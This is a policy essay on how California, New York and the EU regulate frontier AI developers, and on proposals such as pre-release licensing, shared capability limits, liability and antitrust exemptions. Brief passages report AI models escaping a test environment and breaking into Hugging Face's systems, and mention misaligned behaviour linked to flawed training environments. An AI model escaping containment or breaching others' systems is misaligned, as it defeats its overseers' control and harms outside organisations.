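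The best argument for this approach is that little is known about which safeguards work. Engineers know what a roof strap does in a storm, but Anthropic could not always tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. If a law had required a particular test in 2025, companies might have been optimising for the wrong thing a year later. Disclosure lets outsiders compare several approaches, and lawmakers can set a minimum once they have better evidence. King and Lenox got that kind of evidence about Responsible Care from compulsory emissions reports.

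Disclosure also requires fairly little extra work, because developers had already begun to publish frameworks. But California's legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

One objection to relying on disclosure is that information changes a company's conduct only if readers can understand it and act on it. Crash ratings helped car buyers because one organisation crashed every car in the same way and graded each one. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds and remove trade secrets from what it publishes, so even an expert would struggle to rank two companies by safety. Customers who could tell which company was safer would still have little reason to pay for measures that protect strangers.

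Not knowing which safeguard is best is also a weak reason to set no minimum. Lawmakers could forbid companies to release a dangerous model without a misuse filter, even if they can't tell which filter works best.

### Who sets the level?

California and New York require a large developer to state its own level of safety and keep to it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

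A developer could write a framework in which its chief executive reads the test results and decides whether the risk is worth taking. Such a framework would seem to comply with SB 53 as long as it covered the ten subjects. It would look thin under New York's law, which requires the company to describe its approach "in detail", but it would not be illegal.

The EU comes closer to setting a required level of safety. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, explain which it considers acceptable and why, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Its safety framework must also be "at least state-of-the-art".

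Independent evaluators must also test the model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company may skip this step if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

The Code gives no number for acceptable risk, so developers still make the first decision about what is acceptable, but the AI Office can reject their reasoning. This resembles the duty to take reasonable care in negligence law, which has little definite meaning until someone applies it to a case. Such a standard can become stricter as safeguards improve, without a new law, but developers cannot be sure in advance that they have met it.

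### If a developer weakens its plan because rivals are ahead

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back a model until the model's filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests. The filter blocks only 80 percent, and a rival has just released a model of similar ability.

In California, the developer would break the law by releasing the model under its old framework, but it could lawfully release the model after changing 95 to 80. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not restrict which justifications count, so the developer could apparently cite a rival's release of its own model. A developer could also add a clause on rivals in advance to the framework the law requires, like the one in OpenAI's voluntary policy, so that weakening the filter would comply with the framework.

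SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, including statements about the change, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

One part of SB 53 does resist competitive pressure. The law excludes the risk from dangerous information that is already public, unless the only other source is another AI model. A rival's careless release therefore doesn't shorten the list of risks the framework must address, though it could under Meta's policy.

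In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework the law requires, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons for the change, and it published both anyway.

The developer would have the same options in New York. The regulator there may ask for more information, but the RAISE Act gives it no express power to reject a framework.

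In the EU, a signatory would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the complete new framework within five business days. It would also have to argue that a filter blocking 80 percent leaves the risk acceptable and is still state of the art. That would be difficult if the rival's filter blocks 95 percent, and the developer would still have to show that its own risk is acceptable even if the rival has no filter. Officials who disagree can demand changes or restrict the model's sale, though nobody yet knows whether the AI Office would do so over the strength of one filter.

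Under the EU's rules, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. This exemption makes sense because a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker model, but it also means a rival's release can remove a company's security obligations.

### One framework for the law, another for everything else

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. It did not explain this separation when it announced version 3.0 of the policy, but SB 53 is a likely reason. Under that law, California can fine a company for failing to follow its own compliance framework. If Anthropic put the ambitious goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap into that framework, it might break the law each time it missed one.

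OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and its Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks.

The practice is defensible, because without it the company that promised the most would face the greatest legal risk. But it also means that the best-known safety policies may not be the ones a state can enforce, and that companies have a reason to keep the enforceable ones modest.

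Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework may not fully protect a developer. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's voluntary policy arguably fits that description. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company tells the public about its voluntary policy. Anthropic can change that policy freely, but it would take a legal risk if it claimed to follow a safeguard it had quietly dropped.

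### A million dollars against Anthropic's revenue

A legal duty raises the expected penalty, *pF*, above zero, but by how much depends partly on the size of the fine.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. It would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, but only about 0.003 percent of the $33.24 billion in revenue that Anthropic's share filing reportedly showed for nine months of 2026.

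The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would come to about $1 billion on the same nine months of revenue, roughly a thousand times as much. The actual limit is based on a full year's worldwide turnover.

Suppose Anthropic would have to delay a model by a week to follow its framework, and the delay would cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $8.5 million. A profit-seeking company would rather pay California's $1 million fine than wait, even if it were certain to be caught. With a possible fine of $1 billion, a chance of detection just under 1 percent would be enough to make it wait.

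This comparison uses the maximum fine in both cases, which regulators rarely impose. California's limit also applies to each violation, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. A court might count a missing test as one violation or as one per model. A developer found to have broken its own safety plan could also lose customers, alarm its investors and strengthen the case of anyone suing it for harm, but these consequences depend more on reputation and ordinary liability than on the fine.

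### The complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

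OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published test results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework and had given Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks. The Midas Project replied that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, although OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that July.

The Midas Project could make this complaint because OpenAI had promised something specific and anyone could see that it was missing. If the framework had promised only to "consider" loss of control, no outsider could have shown a breach. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguely. The group cannot sue OpenAI under the law because only the attorney general may seek the penalty, which would be at most $3 million for three violations.

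California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*). The accusations include deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*).

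Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than those under SB 53. It covers conduct that harms or endangers a community, so it doesn't depend on what a company promised in its framework. If the claim succeeds, developers may come to fear general law more than SB 53.

### The break-in that California's reporting rule missed

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The duty covers critical safety incidents, most kinds of which involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. New York copied this definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would not have applied either.

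OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants it to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had by then introduced its own monitoring, so the requirement would mainly impose new costs on competitors that had not, though that does not make it a bad proposal.

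The EU's Code is broader and requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the EU also heard about the incident late. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

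### The AI Office begins work

On 2 August, the EU gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews called Brussels the world's top AI regulator (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), but the unit that evaluates models had a staff of 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

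The office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models got additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office assumed in its requests that companies had already prepared their documents.

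The office also opened separate channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. These could help a small regulator find breaches. Requesting information is a much earlier enforcement step than imposing a fine, and the office hasn't yet shown how it will judge whether a developer's risk is acceptable.

### Cuts and delays

Lawmakers have weakened several of these duties before or soon after passing them. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendments cut both limits by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An early version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluations. Legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. CSIS attributes the fragility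 of outside evaluation requirements to industry opposition, although Illinois approved a bill in 2026 that keeps one.

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, but not the duties of frontier developers. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, on 2 August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point. This delay matters less for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises their developers directly.

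### Attempts to override the states

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill but dropped the ban. The Trump administration then tried to discourage states from regulating AI. An action plan published in July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

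In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework to replace state laws it considered burdensome. In June it issued an order under which companies may choose to give the government early access to new models. By then Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53.

Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies a different set of rules in every state. That is a reasonable aim, and California applied the same reasoning in SB 53, which bars cities and counties from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The argument is weaker for frontier developers at present, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. The two laws still differ, mostly in deadlines, filings and fines, but a company can meet both reporting rules by using the shorter deadline.

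CSIS suggests that Congress could use the state laws as a model. A federal law with the same duties and larger fines would strengthen the state requirements. If a federal law instead overrode the state laws without requiring developers to publish and follow a safety plan, only the EU would have binding rules of this kind. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

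## Proposals for binding AI safety requirements

California and New York let each developer choose its own level of safety, and even the EU leaves the first judgement to the developer. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several large AI companies asked for stricter rules that would bind them all. Legal scholars and state legislators were already working on other proposals. None of the proposals below had become law by early December.

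A developer keeps a safeguard if *b* + *pF* ≥ *c*, where *b* is the market reward for the safeguard, *p* is the chance that someone catches a breach, *F* is the penalty for a breach, and *c* is the cost of the safeguard. Each proposal changes a different part of this condition.

### Permission before training or release

In June 2026 Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. He argued that frontier models should undergo technical testing as aircraft do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. In his November essay, Amodei extends the idea to training and internal use, and proposes five principles for a federal law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

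1. A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside testers examine the model, and may block its release or further training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in large banks.
4. The company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
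5. No company may train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle resembles the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer. Amodei still calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

The power to block a model raises *F*, because a company that can't use or sell a model loses everything it hoped to earn from it. Embedded evaluators raise *p*, since they could notice a breach months before release. Applying the same rules to rivals lowers *c*, because a careful company loses fewer customers to them.

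The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models at an increasing rate. Researchers would keep using the older model during the wait, so the delay to their work depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as unaided work, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company does 180 days' worth of unaided work instead of 270. It then needs 30 days with the new model to make up the difference, so the wait has delayed it by 30 days. If the new model instead makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 72 days. The rule therefore delays a company only slightly when models improve gradually, and much more when they improve rapidly. A company could try to avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, none of which counts as a significantly more capable model.

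An official who can block a model also needs to know when to do it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX partly because it relied on what Boeing told it. An overly cautious regulator might delay harmless models for months, while a compliant one might approve dangerous models and reassure the public. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a good partial answer because they would see the evidence themselves. Their effectiveness depends largely on who employs them. Bank supervisors work for the government, but the evaluators now at Anthropic are there at the company's invitation.

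### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", made the same accusation about the November plan. Some critics who favour regulation also distrust the plan's author, Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

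Amodei's plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, so most small firms would avoid the burden. A commentary in Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for such companies, but warns that legal definitions of AI may not fit future models, so a small firm could be covered by accident. A start-up that wants to compete with Anthropic would eventually lose the exemption and have to pay for testers and evaluators out of much smaller revenue. But the waiting period would often restrict the leader most, because the leader has the strongest model and can't use it for research while others catch up. It would be odd for a dominant company to want this rule if its only aim were to stay ahead.

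Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Anthropic's legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would give states less authority over frontier safety. It would let them regulate subjects such as child safety, but not the specific safety functions that a federal law covers.

Within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposed it. It is easier for executives to support a slower pace in general than a law that lets an official stop their own company's model, and the November principles are still an outline.

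In the spring, the White House came close to requiring government review of AI models before release. CSIS reports that the White House studied the idea after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, wanted models released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made the review voluntary. That same month, the government used export controls to bar people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and Fable. The government can therefore already restrict a model quickly, but export controls only limit who can use it and don't set a safety standard for the model itself.

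### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how capable their models may become before safety methods catch up. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

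A shared limit lowers *c*, because if every developer stops at the same point, none loses customers to a faster rival. The proposal does not raise *pF*, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

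OpenAI did suggest a yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

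perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had guessed each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the perplexity is about 2.7.

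Pachocki's case rests on the view that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, or compress, a huge body of text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, accepts that how well a model predicts text has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for setting limits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

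### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz found an even larger gap in OpenAI's figures, where GPT-5.2 has about the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have let through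 nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. A developer might change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. Companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 20 tokens and another splits it into 25, they can predict the whole passage equally well and still get different scores per token. Measuring per character would fix that problem, but it wouldn't stop a company from deliberately making its score worse.

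The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A rough estimate suggests that a limit would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held elsewhere, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a limit. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect and doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, since companies facing a limit would put more effort into everything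 it doesn't cover.

Kaplan would keep the loss measure and add others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that outsiders could track, including the share of AI research done by AI and how each company divides its computing power. Companies would find it harder to game several measures at once than a single one, but they would also have more to argue about when the measures disagree. Two leading developers have now published comparable curves, which is more progress than most such proposals make. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will have difficulty getting all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

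### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) argues that governments lack the skills to write detailed rules for AI. Jack Clark later helped to found Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Under their proposal, a government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for delivery drones, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company covered would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would devise the tests and rules, compete on price and quality, and risk losing their licences if the companies they oversee missed the target.

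Private regulators should raise *p*, because they could pay enough to hire people who understand the technology. Competition between them should also lower *c* by rewarding cheaper ways to reach the same outcome. If a regulator were licensed in several countries, companies might not have to follow a separate set of rules in each.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, as the makers of Grenfell Tower's cladding materials found certifiers who wanted to please them. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators. The condition for keeping a safeguard then applies to the regulators too. If leniency brings a regulator an extra $5 million a year in fees and its licence is worth $50 million, the government needs at least a one-in-ten chance each year of catching it and revoking its licence.

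Officials could judge a drone regulator by counting crashes. But a filter against biological weapons may face no serious attacker for years, so a strict regulator and a lax one would have the same record. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped to get from them. The design looks much better suited to common accidents than to rare catastrophes.

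California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but the bill as introduced gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. It did not pass that year. Fathom, a non-profit that promoted the bill, now calls such bodies independent verification organisations.

The legal defence raises *b*, the reward for getting certified, but lowers the penalty for causing harm afterwards. If the certifier is lax, the public loses the protection of both certification and liability. But without some such reward, few developers would volunteer for certification. Amodei rejects this trade, arguing that complying with AI law should not protect a company from liability (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His own plan adopts only the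 licensed testers and makes their testing compulsory.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes, so *F* grows with the damage. Regulators do not have to decide in advance which safeguards work. Under the rule Amodei prefers, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A stricter rule would make it pay even for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented. That would give it a reason to look for safeguards that courts have not yet considered, but could also discourage useful products.

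States are already suing OpenAI under existing law. Florida sued in June 2026, eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, and California sued in November. The October complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Liability is most likely to succeed in cases like these, because the alleged victims are known and their conversations with the chatbot may survive as evidence.

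Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't pay the damages. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its model causes a disaster costing $5 trillion. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance, saving the public $2.5 billion a year on average. But the developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million a year on average. Because that is less than the safeguard costs, the developer leaves it out.

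Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. If the developer had to carry $500 billion of cover and its insurer priced the risk correctly, the safeguard would cut its premium by about $250 million, so the company would install it. An insurer also has a reason to inspect its customers, as the nuclear operators' insurer did when it based premiums on INPO's grades.

But private insurers would struggle to provide that much cover, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. A government could cover the largest losses, as governments do for some other disasters, but if it charges too little, developers again have no reason to be careful. Insurers might also refuse to cover the most dangerous models at any price. Where cover is compulsory, they would in effect be banning those models.

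*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes another way to address the risk that a company would go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe it caused. When a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen, while the company still had money to pay them. A jury would have to estimate how close the disaster had been, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

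Mowshowitz calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, and Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Ordinary liability needs no new statute, but compulsory catastrophe insurance and Weil's punitive damages are still proposals.

### Agreements among rivals

Developers could also agree to slow development. That would lower *c* for each of them, and economic models suggest that the agreement can last if each company quickly notices when another speeds up. But American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a company that violates it can owe its victims three times their losses.

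*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Sharing test methods or incident reports would probably survive that review. A joint pause is a much harder case. If rivals agree to stop developing a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous ability, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence.

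Uncertainty about how regulators would respond may be enough to deter companies from working together on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already on the market. Felstead suggests that they may have feared regulators. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety but would also reveal more commercial secrets.

By Kaplan's account, OpenAI's Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits individually. A company that sets and publishes its own limit is acting alone, which is usually lawful even if others then do the same. Altman and Brockman ask the companies to agree, which is closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. Felstead draws a similar distinction about OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that is close to building AGI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own,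 but the rival would presumably have to accept its help.

Felstead describes several ways to reduce the risk:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. The change would allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger, under a transparent process that outsiders can review.
- It could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats.
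- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024, and add AI safety to them.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular agreement before they sign it.

An exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to act as a cartel. If the leading developers all agreed to delay a cheaper model, they could keep charging more for the old one. Felstead's time limits and outside review would reduce that danger but not remove it. Amodei's waiting period largely avoids the problem, unlike a voluntary pause, because the law would require every developer to wait and companies wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.

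### China and open-weight models

Rules that slow American companies may help developers elsewhere. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each waiting period delays a company by 30 days, a six-month lead would cover six of them, but only two if the delay is 72 days. Opponents of binding limits can fairly argue that the rule causes the most delay when progress is fastest, which is also when a lead matters most.

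Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by other means, and he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. He also wants talks with Beijing, and notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Whether it does depends on whether export controls work and how much Chinese developers can learn from American models and published research. If the controls fail, the rule could not last more than a few generations of models without Chinese cooperation.

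Open-weight models are harder to control, because no government can recall a file that people in other countries have already copied. An American licence could stop a domestic company from publishing dangerous weights and restrict which foreign models American businesses use, but a criminal abroad would ignore both restrictions. None of the five designs solves this, but they would still help as long as open models trail the best closed ones, since a dangerous ability would then usually appear first at a company subject to the law. Governments and software makers could use the months before an open model caught up to repair vulnerable systems or prepare for an outbreak.
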